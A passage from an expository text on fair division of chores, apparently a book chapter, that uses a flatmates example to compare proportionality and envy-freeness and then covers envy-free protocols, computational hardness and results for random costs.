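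When doing several chores together costs a person more than the sum of their separate costs, the fair share is too loose a limit. Suppose three people can split 12 hours of work in any way, and fatigue makes the cost of a shift equal to the square of its length. One person working all 12 hours would bear a cost of 144, so each person's fair share is 48. An equal split into 4-hour shifts costs each person only 16. If two people instead work 6 hours each and the third does nothing, the two who work each bear a cost of 36. This division is still proportional because 36 is well below 48, even though it more than doubles their cost compared with the equal split.

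Bogomolnaia and Moulin make the corresponding complaint about goods in their paper on money and prices. They imagine two agents who each value the whole set of goods at 1. Frugal is fully satisfied by any single good, while Greedy gets no value from anything less than the whole set. A guarantee of 1/n of the total is worth the same to both, even though Frugal is much easier to share with, since she and any partner can produce at least as much value together as Greedy and that partner can. Bogomolnaia and Moulin therefore reject 1/n as a "repugnant" reading of fairness for general preferences, though they also show that it is the best possible guarantee when values are additive.

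Differences in taste can make it impossible to avoid hurting someone. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *Guarantees in Fair Division* gives an example in which two people must complete 10 hours of an activity between them. One likes it in moderation, and x hours are worth x(12 − x) to her. The other gets x(x − 6), so a short spell is worse than nothing for him and a long one is good. Two people like her would do 5 hours each and get 35 apiece. Two people like him would do best if one did all 10 hours, and neither would fall below 0. When she is paired with him, she needs between 5 and 7 hours to get at least 35, which leaves him with 3 to 5 hours and a loss of at least 5.

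A weaker guarantee is still possible if small changes in a share cause only small changes in its value. Kuhn's generalization of the lone-divider method then gives each agent a share worth at least as much to her as the best piece in the worst division anyone could present to her. For a divisible chore with additive costs, this guarantee equals the fair share.

Many groups can reduce the problem by combining chores on their list. If the errands all depend on one trip, the flatmates can list them as a single chore with a cost of 1, and additivity is a reasonable assumption again. However, this creates a larger indivisible chore, which makes it more likely that somebody has to exceed her fair share.

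### What is on the list

The fair share is a fraction of an agent's cost for the whole list, so it changes whenever that cost does. Suppose the flatmates agree to walk a neighbor's dog. Ana is terrified of dogs and puts the cost at 12, as much as all the other chores together. Ben enjoys the walks and Cem doesn't mind them, so both report 0. Ben gets the job. The household has no more unpleasant work than before, but Ana's total rises to 24 and her fair share from 4 to 8.

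She could never have had to cook under the old list. Now an allocation in which she cooks and shops, Ben does the laundry and walks the dog, and Cem cleans the bathroom is proportional:

| | Old limit | Burden before | New limit | Burden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cem | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The old division, with the dog added to Ben's chores, is also still proportional, so the household doesn't have to treat Ana this way. But proportionality no longer rules it out. A new chore with a burden of 24 for her would raise her limit to 12, and the others could then leave her all four of the original chores.

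The argument from identical people supports the higher limit. Three copies of Ana would have to walk the dog themselves, and each would bear a burden of 8. Because Ben likes dogs, Ana avoids a task she dreads, and on this view she should be willing to do more in return. The argument is stronger if the household would have to walk the dog even without Ben than if it would never have agreed to the task without him.

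Resource monotonicity, a standard principle for dividing goods, requires that adding something to the common pot leave every beneficiary at least as well off. Moulin (2016) calls it a compelling and popular form of solidarity. The natural counterpart for chores is that adding one should make nobody better off. The new chore in the table fails this test, because it cuts Ben's burden from 3 to 1 while raising Ana's from 2 to 8. If anyone may propose additions to the list, Ben has a reason to propose tasks that he enjoys and Ana hates.

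The household could first give away every chore that somebody will do at no cost and then calculate the fair shares, which would bring Ana's limit back to 4. But if the dog costs Ben 0.1 instead of 0, the rule no longer applies and Ana's limit jumps to 8, although Ben's burden has barely changed. Raising the cut-off above zero would only move the jump to a different cost. Ana might instead complain that her chores cost her 8, while Cem's only chore, the bathroom, would cost her 3. Her fair share gives her no basis for this complaint, because it limits only the cost of her own bundle.

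## Proportionality and envy-freeness compared

Ana's complaint about the dog is that Cem's load looks lighter to her than her own. Envy-freeness is the criterion that gives weight to this kind of complaint. An agent envies another if, by her own costs, the other's bundle would burden her less than the one she has. An allocation is envy-free, or EF, if nobody envies anybody:

c_i(X_i) ≤ c_i(X_j) for all agents i and j.

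Ana applies her own cost function to both bundles, so it doesn't matter what the bathroom costs Cem. Her chores cost her 8 and the bathroom would cost her 3, so the allocation isn't envy-free, although it is proportional. The scale of an agent's costs doesn't affect the result here either, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

Thomson explains that by "envy" economists mean only that an agent would rather have another agent's bundle, whatever she feels about its owner. He mentions a more neutral term for "envy-free" that Louis Gevers suggested, "permutation-proof".

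Economists usually credit envy-freeness to Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967 as a test of how fairly an economy distributes its resources, but it is older. Heilmann and Wintein's *No envy* traces it to a 1930 article in Dutch by the economist Jan Tinbergen, who worked it out with graphs and equations. Few people abroad could read the article, and it appeared in English only in 2021, as *Mathematical Psychology*. *No envy* also retells a story from the late 1920s, in which Tinbergen, then a doctoral student, asked his supervisor, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, what fairness was. Ehrenfest answered that things are fair if neither of two people wants what the other has. This story is much weaker evidence than the article because it comes from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who heard it from Tinbergen in the 1960s.

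Mathematicians studying cake-cutting arrived at envy-freeness separately. Dehghani, Farhadi and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-free Chore Division for An Arbitrary Number of Agents*, credit George Gamow and Marvin Stern with proposing it in the 1950s as a stronger requirement than Steinhaus's proportionality.

### Why envy-freeness implies proportionality

In the household's first proportional allocation, Ana shops, Ben cooks and does the laundry, and Cem cleans the bathroom. Each row below gives one agent's costs for all three bundles:

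| Costs to | Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Cem's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cem | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 12, the agent's cost for all the chores, so the row's average is her fair share of 4. An allocation is proportional if each agent's own bundle costs her no more than the average of her row. It is envy-free if her own bundle is the cheapest in her row, or tied for cheapest. This allocation is both proportional and envy-free.

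Since the smallest number in a row cannot exceed the average, every envy-free allocation is proportional. To write this out, take any agent i in an envy-free allocation. For each agent j, including i herself, c_i(X_i) ≤ c_i(X_j). Adding up these n inequalities gives

n · c_i(X_i) ≤ c_i(X_1) + … + c_i(X_n) = c_i(M),

and dividing by n gives the fair share. Li and colleagues add up inequalities in the same way to connect relaxed versions of the two criteria.

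With two agents, the converse also holds. If Ana's chores make up at most half of the total cost by her own valuation, then Ben's make up at least half, so she doesn't envy him. The two criteria can therefore differ only when there are at least three agents.

The equality at the end of the proof depends on additive costs. It fails for the flatmates' errands that all depend on one trip into town. If each of the three flatmates runs at least one errand, everyone bears a cost of 1 and nobody envies anybody, but the fair share is 1/3. The costs of the three bundles add up to 3, while the whole list costs only 1. Sun and colleagues found that envy-freeness also no longer implies the minimax share when costs are submodular.

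Fatigue does not stop envy-freeness from implying proportionality. If the cost of a shift is the square of its length, the bundles together cost less than the whole list would, so an agent who envies no one still bears at most a fair share. But a proportional division between two agents can now leave one envious, so the two properties are no longer equivalent in that case. Suppose two people split 12 hours of work into shifts of 8 and 4. The longer shift costs 64, which is within the fair share of 144/2 = 72, but the person who works it would prefer the other shift, which costs 16.

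The proof also holds if some chores remain undone, because the bundles then cost each agent at most c_i(M) in total. It fails for goods if some are left unallocated. Heilmann and Wintein remark that a group could get rid of envy by throwing away the cake, but nobody would then have a fair share of it.

With unequal obligations, each agent can compare costs per unit of obligation, and envy-freeness becomes c_i(X_i)/s_i ≤ c_i(X_j)/s_j. Multiplying both sides by s_i s_j and summing over all j gives c_i(X_i) ≤ s_i · c_i(M), which is weighted proportionality.

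### Proportional allocations with envy

If the laundry moves from Ben to Ana, her burden rises from 2 to 3, Ben's falls from 3 to 2, and Cem still cleans the bathroom, a burden of 4. The allocation is still proportional. But Ben now only cooks, which would be a burden of 3 for Cem, so Cem now envies Ben even though his own work has not changed.

Cem easily becomes envious because his own bundle costs him exactly his fair share of 4. The other two bundles cost him 8 in total, so he envies someone unless they cost him exactly 4 each. Ana was less prone to envy before the move because her own chore cost her only 2. Of the household's seven proportional allocations, only the original is envy-free, so a group that wants a single answer could use envy-freeness to choose.

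The move might also be right. If Ben spends half of every week elsewhere and owes half as much as the others, Cem should compare his cost of 4 with 6, which is twice his cost for Ben's cooking. Under this weighted test, nobody envies anyone in the new allocation.

Tastes can also force a proportional allocation to leave someone idle. Suppose there are two chores, x and y:

| | x | y | Fair share |
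|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Cem | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Cem can do neither chore within his fair share, Ana can do only x, and Ben can do only y. The only proportional allocation therefore gives x to Ana, y to Ben and nothing to Cem, so Ana and Ben both envy Cem. Since an envy-free allocation would have to be proportional, no envy-free allocation exists for this household.

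The same thing happens whenever there are fewer chores than agents and every chore is a burden to everyone, because at least one agent gets no chore and every agent with a chore envies her.

### Should other people's bundles matter?

*Fair Division with Social Impact* (2024) classes envy-freeness as a comparison-based criterion and proportionality as a share-based one, which depends only on what an agent receives herself. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Thomson describes a variant called average no-envy, under which each agent should like her bundle at least as much as the average of what the others receive. For chores with additive costs, the condition is

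c_i(X_i) ≤ (c_i(M) − c_i(X_i)) / (n − 1),

and multiplying by n − 1 and collecting terms gives c_i(X_i) ≤ c_i(M)/n. So average no-envy and proportionality are the same test. An agent who insists on her fair share is in effect comparing herself with the average of the others, while an agent who insists on envy-freeness compares herself with whoever has the lightest load in her eyes.

Thomson justifies using the average by arguing that how the others divide their total among themselves should not concern the agent. Caragiannis, Garg and colleagues (2022) say more bluntly in *Existence and Computation of Epistemic EFX Allocations* that once an agent has her due share, what others get is "none of her business". Cem's case supports this view, since moving the laundry involved only Ana and Ben, and Cem cleans the same bathroom as before.

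Voluntary trades can destroy envy-freeness. Caragiannis and colleagues construct an envy-free division of nine goods among three agents, two of whom then swap a pair of goods each. The swap raises the value of each trader's bundle from 102 to 120 by her own valuation. The third agent holds a single good worth 25 to her. She valued each of the other bundles at 22 before the swap, but one of them is now worth 40 to her, so she envies its owner. The division is still proportional, because a third of the total is worth 23 to her. Trades that leave none of the traders worse off can never destroy proportionality, because nobody's burden rises. A household that insisted on envy-freeness would sometimes have to forbid a swap that benefited both members making it.

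Cem can reply that the chores belong to the whole household, which decides together who does what, and ask why it gave Ben a job that Cem would have preferred to his own. One answer is that Ben minds the bathroom far more than Cem does, at a cost of 6, so exchanging the two chores would reduce Cem's burden by 1 and increase Ben's by 4. But that answer compares burdens between people, which both criteria are meant to avoid.

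### The idle flatmate

Cem's idleness is harder to defend than the laundry. If the three could split x and y equally, each would bear 4. In the proportional allocation, Ana and Ben still bear 4 and Cem bears 0, so he gets the whole benefit of the group's differences in taste because he dislikes both chores equally.

Cem might not even be reporting his true costs. Suppose x really costs him 4 and y costs him 8, as for Ana. If he reports these costs, the household can give x to either of them, so he may have to do it. If he reports 6 and 6 instead, he is certain to be idle. A group that insists on envy-freeness prevents this, because anyone who reports a positive cost for her own bundle envies an idle agent, whatever that agent reports.

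Defenders of proportionality can answer that giving Cem work increases the total burden. If he did a whole chore, he would bear 6, well above his share. If the household can split the chores, Cem can do a quarter of each, Ana the rest of x and Ben the rest of y. Each then bears 3 and nobody envies anybody, but the total rises from 8 to 9. I think many households would accept that increase.

The errands example is a worse case. Envy-freeness requires every flatmate to run at least one errand, so three people go into town when one would be enough.

 

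A proportional division can give two agents with the same cost function unequal burdens. Suppose dishes, bins and the cellar cost both Ana and Ben 2, 4 and 6, and cost Cem 5, 5 and 2. If Ana does the dishes, Ben takes out the bins and Cem clears the cellar, everyone is within the fair share of 4. But Ben bears twice as much as Ana, even though their cost functions are the same. This violates the principle that Thomson calls "equal treatment of equals". Envy-freeness guarantees it, because if two agents have the same cost function and their bundles differ in cost, the one with the higher cost envies the other.

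### What an agent has to know

Ana can check whether she is doing more than her fair share if she knows her own costs, the full list of chores and the number of agents. To check for envy, she must also know who does what, but she doesn't need to know anyone else's costs. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that giving agents this information may be impossible or inappropriate where people expect privacy. *Maximin-Aware Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) gives the example of a planner who hands out tasks and must not tell any agent what the others received.

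This practical argument works well in a large firm but poorly in a shared flat, where everyone can see who does the cooking. It also concerns only who can verify the result. An organizer who knows all the bundles can check for envy on everyone's behalf, and an allocation that people accept only until they compare bundles isn't obviously fair.

Epistemic envy-freeness, which Haris Aziz and others introduced in 2018, is a compromise for agents who see only their own bundles. An agent is satisfied if the remaining chores *could* be distributed among the others so that she would envy nobody. Applying the summing proof to that distribution shows that she is within her fair share. For divisible chores the converse also holds, since an agent within her fair share can imagine the others splitting the rest evenly. With whole chores, the criterion lies strictly between proportionality and envy-freeness.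 Four of the household's seven proportional allocations meet it. One that fails gives Ben the shopping and the laundry, a load of 4. Only cooking and the bathroom are left, at 2 and 6, and however Ana and Cem divide them, one of the two has a lighter load than Ben.

Other researchers limit whom an agent can see. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (2019) lists several models in which agents belong to a social network and observe only their neighbors' bundles. Envy-freeness among neighbors can be a very weak guarantee. Suppose Ana and Ben each do half of the work and see only each other, while Cem does nothing. Neither Ana nor Ben envies the other, but each does more than the proportional share of a third.

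### Whether fairness is about comparison

Some philosophers regard comparison as central to fairness. According to an *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian, Ronald Dworkin's ideal of equality of resources, published in 1981, relies heavily on envy-free allocation. Heilmann and Wintein illustrate the appeal of envy-freeness with jobs. Someone with an easy job and a low salary may not envy someone with a hard job and a high one. Envy-freeness applies to the whole package, so people can have very different lives without grounds for complaint.

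Envy-freeness also protects agents from a padded list of chores. When the household took on the dog, Ana's fair share rose from 4 to 8, and it became proportional for her to cook and shop. But her comparison with Cem didn't change, because neither of them walks the dog. She would still envy him for having only the bathroom, so the new arrangement is not envy-free, whereas the old division with the dog added to Ben's chores is. This protection fails if Ben and Cem each take on something Ana dreads, because she would then envy neither of them even if she did all the original chores. With two agents, envy-freeness gives no protection beyond the fair share, because the two criteria coincide.

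But envy can arise from a difference that everyone thinks is justified. If Ana hurts her back and does only the laundry, Ben and Cem both envy her, so the allocation is not envy-free even though she needs the relief. Proportionality allows light loads more readily, because it compares each person's load only with their own fair share. It doesn't help in this household, since Ben would bear 5, more than his fair share. In a larger group, however, where the others could take on Ana's chores without exceeding their fair shares, relieving her would be proportional but not envy-free.

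The choice between proportionality and envy-freeness depends largely on why loads differ. Envy is weak evidence of unfairness if people have agreed to exempt someone or have traded among themselves. But if one person has simply ended up better off than the others, as Cem does with x and y, comparing each load with the fair share does not reveal it.

### Envy-free procedures for divisible chores

An envy-free division always exists if the chores can be cut anywhere, but it is much harder to find than a proportional one. Cut-and-choose works for two people. With more people, the proportional procedures can leave someone envious because they let people leave early. Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates* explains that someone who takes an early slice may later see one she would rather have. Ben, for example, left with a piece whose burden he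 rated at 4 and would have preferred the part that Ana ended up with.

John Selfridge and John Conway each found an envy-free method for dividing a cake among three people in the 1960s. Reza Oskui found a similar one for chores, which Dehghani and colleagues describe as more complicated, with nine cuts instead of five. It goes like this:

1. Ana cuts the chores into three pieces of equal cost to her. If Ben and Cem find different pieces lightest, each takes his favorite, Ana takes the third, and they are done.
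2. If Ben and Cem both want the same piece, each marks how much he would have to trim from the other two to make them as light as that one. On each piece the group makes the smaller of the two trims and puts the trimmings aside.
3. Ana takes whichever trimmed piece she prefers. The other trimmed piece goes to the person whose mark the group used on it, and the third person gets the untrimmed piece.
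4. The person with that other trimmed piece cuts each lot of trimmings into three parts that are equal to him. The holder of the untrimmed piece picks a part first, then Ana, and the cutter takes what is left.

In the household, Ana's three pieces are two thirds of the cooking, the rest of the cooking with the shopping, and the bathroom with the laundry. Ben and Cem both find the first piece lightest. Cem's trims are smaller than Ben's, and they reduce the other pieces to a third of the cooking with a quarter of the shopping, and to half of the bathroom. Ana takes the half of the bathroom, Cem takes the other trimmed piece, and Ben takes the two thirds of the cooking. They then share out the trimmings. The final burdens are 2.75 for Ana, about 3.1 for Ben and 4 for Cem, and nobody envies anyone else.

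Ana doesn't end up envying Ben, even though he picks before her in the last step. His piece of cooking would cost her 4 and her half of the bathroom costs her 1.5, so she starts that step with a lead of 2.5. The trimmings cost her 4 in total. Because she picks second from three parts, she never takes more than half of any lot, so she adds at most 2 and is still ahead of him. This works in general because her lead is at least as large as the costlier of the two lots.

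Still, the household's envy-free allocation of whole chores, with burdens of 2, 3 and 4, is better than this result for Ana and Ben, no worse for Cem, and requires no cutting.

Progress beyond three agents was slow. Peterson and Su's method for four people uses moving knives, which agents slide along the chore until somebody calls out. Computer scientists don't count this as a full solution because no finite series of questions can reproduce a continuous movement. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a finite method for dividing cakes among any number of people in 1995, and Peterson and Su later found one for chores. Both methods always end, but the number of agents alone doesn't limit how long they take. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found bounded methods for cakes, first for four people and then for any number. For chores, even the case of four agents remained open until Dehghani and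 colleagues published the first discrete and bounded protocol for any number.

Their protocol divides the chore over many rounds. In each round, one agent cuts what is left into n pieces that she finds equal, and every agent receives all or part of one piece, without envy. At least one agent takes a whole piece, so in the cutter's view the remainder shrinks by at least a fraction 1/n, and she gains a lead over that agent. The aim is to build up an "irrevocable advantage", which Ana has over Ben if she wouldn't envy him even if she had to do everything that is left.

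Suppose every member of some group has an irrevocable advantage over everyone outside it. The outsiders can then stop taking chores, and the group divides the remainder among its own members by the same protocol, with fewer agents. Nobody in the group will envy an outsider, however the remainder is divided. The outsiders won't envy the group's members either, because the members' loads can only get heavier.

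That position is hard to reach, since an agent may gain leads over some of the others and never over the rest. The protocol therefore has agents exchange pieces from earlier rounds, so that a lead over one person becomes a lead over another. With a cake, the group can persuade someone to accept a different piece by adding a little of the leftover cake to it. With a chore, it has to take some work out of a piece that somebody already holds. That work goes back into the remainder, and as the remainder grows, an irrevocable lead may stop being irrevocable. Dehghani and colleagues have the agents first complete so many rounds that a large set of them follow the same pattern. The protocol changes pieces only in that set. When an exchange in one round creates envy, adjustments to the pieces in many other rounds make up for it.

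## When an exact fair share can be given

A group that can split its chores at any point can always find an envy-free division, and therefore a proportional one. If chores can't be split, whether a proportional division exists depends on the chores. The three flatmates have seven proportional allocations of their weekly chores but none when the cellar needs clearing.

One requirement is easy to check. Whoever does a chore bears at least the cost of that chore, so a proportional allocation can exist only if every chore costs some agent no more than her fair share:

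for every chore e, c_i(e) ≤ c_i(M)/n for at least one agent i.

The weekly list passes, because it rules out only Ana for cooking and only Ben for the bathroom. The cellar fails.

A list of chores can pass this test and still have no proportional allocation. For example, the three equal chores on which cut-and-choose failed each cost less than the fair share of 1.5, but one of the two agents has to do two of them. In a proportional allocation, an agent can do at most one chore that costs her more than half her fair share, so no such allocation exists if more than n chores are that heavy for every agent, as in this example.

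An exact fair share can be impossible even when no chore exceeds the fair share and at most one chore per person exceeds half of it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that four chores cost 9, 7, 3 and 3, so the fair share is 11. No chore exceeds 11, and only two exceed half of it. But if the person who does the chore of cost 9 does any other chore, they bear at least 12, and if they do no other chore, the other person bears 13.

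### Two people who agree

When agents have identical costs, a proportional allocation must give each agent exactly her fair share, because their burdens add up to c(M). For two agents, deciding whether such an allocation exists is the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers that add up to 2T can be split into two sets that each add up to T. Any such list becomes a chore problem if each number is a chore's cost to both agents. The fair share is then T, and a proportional allocation exists exactly when the list can be split this way.

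Ana and Ben must divide five chores, whose burdens they both rate at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so a fair share is 15. One reasonable method is to assign the chores from heaviest to lightest, giving each to whoever has the smaller total so far. Ana gets 8, Ben gets 7 and 6, and Ana gets 5. Both now have 13, so whoever takes the last chore ends up with 17. An exact split does exist, with one person taking 8 and 7 and the other taking 6, 5 and 4. Checking all 16 possible splits would find it, but forty chores have about 550 billion splits.

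Partition is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Here the evidence is an allocation, and checking it takes only a few additions. A question in NP is NP-complete if every other question in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a quick method for answering it would give a quick method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved this. A quick general test for whether a proportional allocation of chores exists would be such a method, because it would settle every Partition problem.

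For small groups, this matters less than it may seem. Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each spread 1,000 points over their chores, as on Spliddit. A computer can go through the chores one at a time and record in a table, for each total Ana might bear, the lowest total Ben could then bear. The table only needs Ana's totals up to 500, her fair share, so it stays small even for hundreds of chores.

Each additional agent adds a dimension to the table, however, so the method becomes impractical for large groups. *Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* (2016) shows that minimax shares are hard to compute, using a variant of Partition in which numbers must be divided into many sets with equal sums. This variant is NP-complete even when the numbers are small. When agents have identical costs, deciding whether a proportional allocation exists is the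 same problem.

### Easier lists

If every chore costs each agent either 0 or 1, it is easy to tell whether every agent can stay within her fair share. *Fair Orientations* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) solves a more general problem, in which some chores can go only to certain agents, by matching chores to agents. When anyone can do any chore, counting is enough. Each chore that costs someone 0 goes to such an agent. The remaining chores cost everyone 1, so the number an agent can take is her fair share, rounded down. A proportional division exists exactly when these numbers add up to at least the number of remaining chores.

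Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem all mind the same four chores, each with a burden of 1, and no others. Each person's fair share is 4/3, so each can take only one chore, and one is left over. Now add two chores that only Ana minds, also with a burden of 1 each. Her total rises to 6 and her fair share to 2, so she can take two of the original chores while Ben and Cem take one each and also do the two new ones. Adding chores has made a proportional allocation possible, but Ana has to do the chore that was left over.

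The question can become hard again when costs vary slightly more. Sun, Wang and Li prove that it is NP-complete when all costs are 1 or 2 and each chore can go to only two particular agents.

Another easy case is when agents rank the chores and the ranks serve as costs, from 1 for the mildest chore to m for the worst. Darmann and Klamler study this for goods in *Proportional Borda allocations*, but their results carry over to chores with the rankings reversed because every agent gets the same number of items. If that number is even, a proportional allocation always exists. To find one, the agents pick in order from first to last, then from last to first, and repeat, always taking the mildest chore left.

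The hardest case for this procedure is a group with identical rankings. With three agents and six chores, the first agent gets the chores ranked 1 and 6, the second gets 2 and 5, and the third gets 3 and 4. Each bears a burden of 7, exactly a third of the total of 21. If the number of agents is odd, the procedure can give exact fair shares for any equal number of chores per agent, as long as it is at least two. Two agents who rank six chores identically cannot both get an exact fair share, because that share is 10.5, but one of them exceeds it by only half a point.

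People who agree completely on how burdensome each chore is can still each get an exact fair share if the chores can be split into bundles of equal total burden. Ranks make this easier because they are evenly spaced, which real burdens rarely are.

### Disagreement creates slack

When agents disagree, the group can give each chore mostly to those who mind it least, and everyone can end up below her fair share. Gagushin, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2025), in *On the Existence of Fair Allocations for Goods and Chores*, turn this into a sufficient condition for lists on which every chore costs everyone something. They start by pretending that the chores are divisible:

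1. Scale each agent's costs so that they add up to 1, which makes every fair share 1/n.
2. Split each chore among the agents in inverse proportion to its cost to them, so that someone who minds it twice as much does half as much of it. Every agent then bears the same cost from that chore, H_e/n, where H_e is the harmonic mean of the agents' costs for chore e (n divided by the sum of the terms 1/c_i(e)).
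3. A harmonic mean is smaller than the ordinary mean unless all the numbers are equal. The ordinary means add up to 1 over the whole list, so the harmonic means add up to some number H that is less than 1 unless the agents agree on everything. Each agent bears H/n, which leaves a slack of (1 − H)/n below her fair share.
4. A rounding method turns the best such division into one with whole chores, and raises no agent's burden by more than the cost of her own worst chore.

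A proportional allocation therefore exists whenever no chore costs anyone more than (1 − H)/n.

In the household, the harmonic means for cooking, the bathroom, shopping and laundry are 3, 4, about 2.8 and 1 on the original scale, where each agent's total is 12. Everyone would bear about 3.6, so the slack is about 0.4. Ana rates cooking at 6, so the household fails the condition badly, even though it has seven proportional allocations. The condition becomes useful when each chore is small compared with the whole list. If the flatmates drew up a single rota for fifteen weeks, the condition would hold, because the slack would grow to about 6.2 while the worst chore would still be rated 6.

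### Random costs

Manurangsi and Suksompong go beyond these conditions and work out how often a proportional allocation exists when costs are random. They draw each agent's cost for each chore independently from one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, whose density stays between two positive constants α and β. The simplest example is the uniform distribution, for which both constants are 1. They say a proportional allocation is likely to exist if the probability that there is one approaches 1 as the number of agents n grows.

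As the number of agents n grows, a proportional allocation is provably likely if the number of chores m also grows without bound, however slowly. For instance, m could grow like log log n, which is only about 2.6 for a million agents.

With uniform costs, the average chore costs 1/2, so an agent's fair share is about m/(2n). The chance that a particular chore costs her less than that is also about m/(2n), so about m/2 agents can do the chore within their fair share, whatever n is. With twenty chores, each chore has about ten suitable agents, and the chance that a given chore has none is roughly one in ten thousand.

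The proof has to place all the chores at once, and the possible placements depend on one another because an agent's fair share depends on all her costs. Manurangsi and Suksompong avoid this difficulty by counting an agent as eligible only for the chore that costs her least, and only if that cost is within her fair share. No agent is then eligible for two chores, so it is enough for each chore to have one eligible agent.

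When m is small compared with n, each agent is eligible for any given chore with probability at least 5 log m / n. The probability that no agent is eligible for it is then at most

(1 − 5 log m / n)^n ≤ 1/m⁵.

With m chores, the probability that any of them lacks an eligible agent is at most 1/m⁴, which vanishes as m grows.

With more chores, but still fewer than 2n, there may well be a chore that is nobody's favorite. The proof then splits the list into on the order of log n shorter lists and treats each one separately. Because costs are additive, an agent who is within her fair share of every short list is within her fair share of the whole. With 2n or more chores, an envy-free allocation is likely to exist, and every envy-free allocation is proportional.

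The number of chores does have to grow for an exact fair share to become almost certain. No chore costs more than 1, so no agent's fair share exceeds m/n. If some chore costs every agent more than m/n, whoever does it bears more than their fair share. For independent uniform costs and a large group, this happens to a given chore with probability close to e^(−m). With three chores that is about 5%, and it stays near 5% as more agents are added.

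With uniform costs, the constants in the theorem's favorite-chore argument require about 1,100 chores and more than 300,000 agents. Proportional allocations probably become common at much smaller sizes, but the proof doesn't cover a case like three flatmates.

### Random costs and envy

Envy-freeness needs many more chores, because everyone has to do at least one. Manurangsi and Suksompong show that an envy-free allocation is likely if m ≥ 2n, using a different method for each range of m:

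- If m is at least a constant times n log n, giving each chore to the agent who minds it least is enough. Her own chores are the ones she finds light, and she rates the others' chores as average or worse.
- If m is smaller and a multiple of n, everyone gets the same number of chores, and the method comes from earlier work on goods. With bundles of equal size, a chore of cost c can stand for a good of value 1 − c.
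- If m is not a multiple of n, the group divides as many chores as it can in this way. At least half of the agents are then likely to be so far ahead of everyone else, by their own costs, that they can take on a few of the remaining chores that they hardly mind without envying anyone.

The last step works only for chores, because giving someone an extra good would make other people envy them, while an extra chore gives nobody a new reason for envy.

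An envy-free allocation is unlikely to exist if m is below about 1.1256n. In any such allocation every agent does at least one chore, so at least 2n − m agents do exactly one, and the others share at most 2(m − n) chores. A chore is a repeated favorite if two or more agents find it the lightest. It cannot be anyone's only chore, because another agent who finds it the lightest would envy the person doing it. The agents with more than one chore must therefore do all the repeated favorites, so no envy-free allocation exists if there are more than 2(m − n) of them.

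Each agent's favorite is a random pick from the m chores, so the expected number of repeated favorites is about

m · (1 − (1 + n/m) · e^(−n/m)).

With 1,000 agents and 1,100 chores, there are about 254 repeated favorites and room for only 200. The standard deviation is at most about 16, so an envy-free allocation is very unlikely. With 1,200 chores, there are about 244 repeated favorites and room for 400, so the argument no longer rules out an envy-free allocation. The number of repeated favorites equals the room for them at m ≈ 1.1256n. Whether an envy-free allocation is likely between that point and m = 2n is an open question.

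Goods need more items by both criteria:

| | Chores | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Likely once m grows without bound | Impossible if m < n, likely if m ≥ n |
| Envy-free | Unlikely below about 1.1256n, likely if m ≥ 2n | Likely if m ≥ 2n and m is a multiple of n; otherwise m generally has to be at least of the order of n log n / log log n |

Proportionality is easier for short lists of chores because most agents can be idle while a few each do something they barely mind.

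### When everyone dislikes the same chores

The random model assumes that some people barely mind each chore, because costs close to 0 are always possible. If every chore instead costs everybody between 1 and 2, an agent's fair share is at most 2m/n. With fewer than n/2 chores, that is below 1, so anyone who does even one chore exceeds their fair share. The result for short lists therefore depends on allowing costs close to 0.

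Agents' costs are also independent in this model. Ben's dislike of cleaning the bathroom doesn't make Ana any more likely to dislike it, whereas in real households most people dread the same jobs. Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, relax this a little by giving each chore its own distribution, so that cleaning the bathroom can be worse than doing the laundry for most people. They find that an envy-free allocation is still likely if m ≥ 5n. But agents' costs are still drawn independently, and costs near 0 remain possible for every chore. Their simulations also suggest that simple methods need many items. With 100 agents, giving each good to whoever values it most left a lot of envy at 1,000 goods and almost none at about 50,000.

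*Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (2025) allows agents' values for the same good to be correlated, but assumes that any two agents disagree about a good by at least some fixed amount on average. *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations* (Manurangsi, 2026) drops additivity. It lets each agent start with any cost function, then relabels the chores at random, separately for each agent. An envy-free allocation is likely to exist if m is a multiple of n and extremely large. In this model, every agent may dread one chore above all others, but they usually won't all dread the same one.

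The opposite holds when all agents have the same random costs. A proportional allocation must then give everyone a bundle costing exactly c(M)/n, and if the costs come from a continuous distribution, such an even split exists with probability zero, however many chores there are. With many chores, the group can still come very close. Even with few, Li and colleagues prove that there is always an allocation in which each agent's cost is at most her fair share once any one chore is removed from her bundle (PROPX).

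## The fair share up to one chore, and the minimax share

PROPX is one of two common ways to relax proportionality for chores that nobody can split. Both keep the limit at c_i(M)/n but forgive each agent one chore. An allocation is proportional up to one chore, or PROP1, if every agent who has any chores can find a chore e in her bundle such that

c_i(X_i \ {e}) ≤ c_i(M)/n,

where X_i \ {e} means her bundle without e. It is proportional up to any chore, or PROPX, if the inequality holds for every chore e in her bundle. To check PROP1, an agent leaves out her costliest chore, and to check PROPX she leaves out her mildest.

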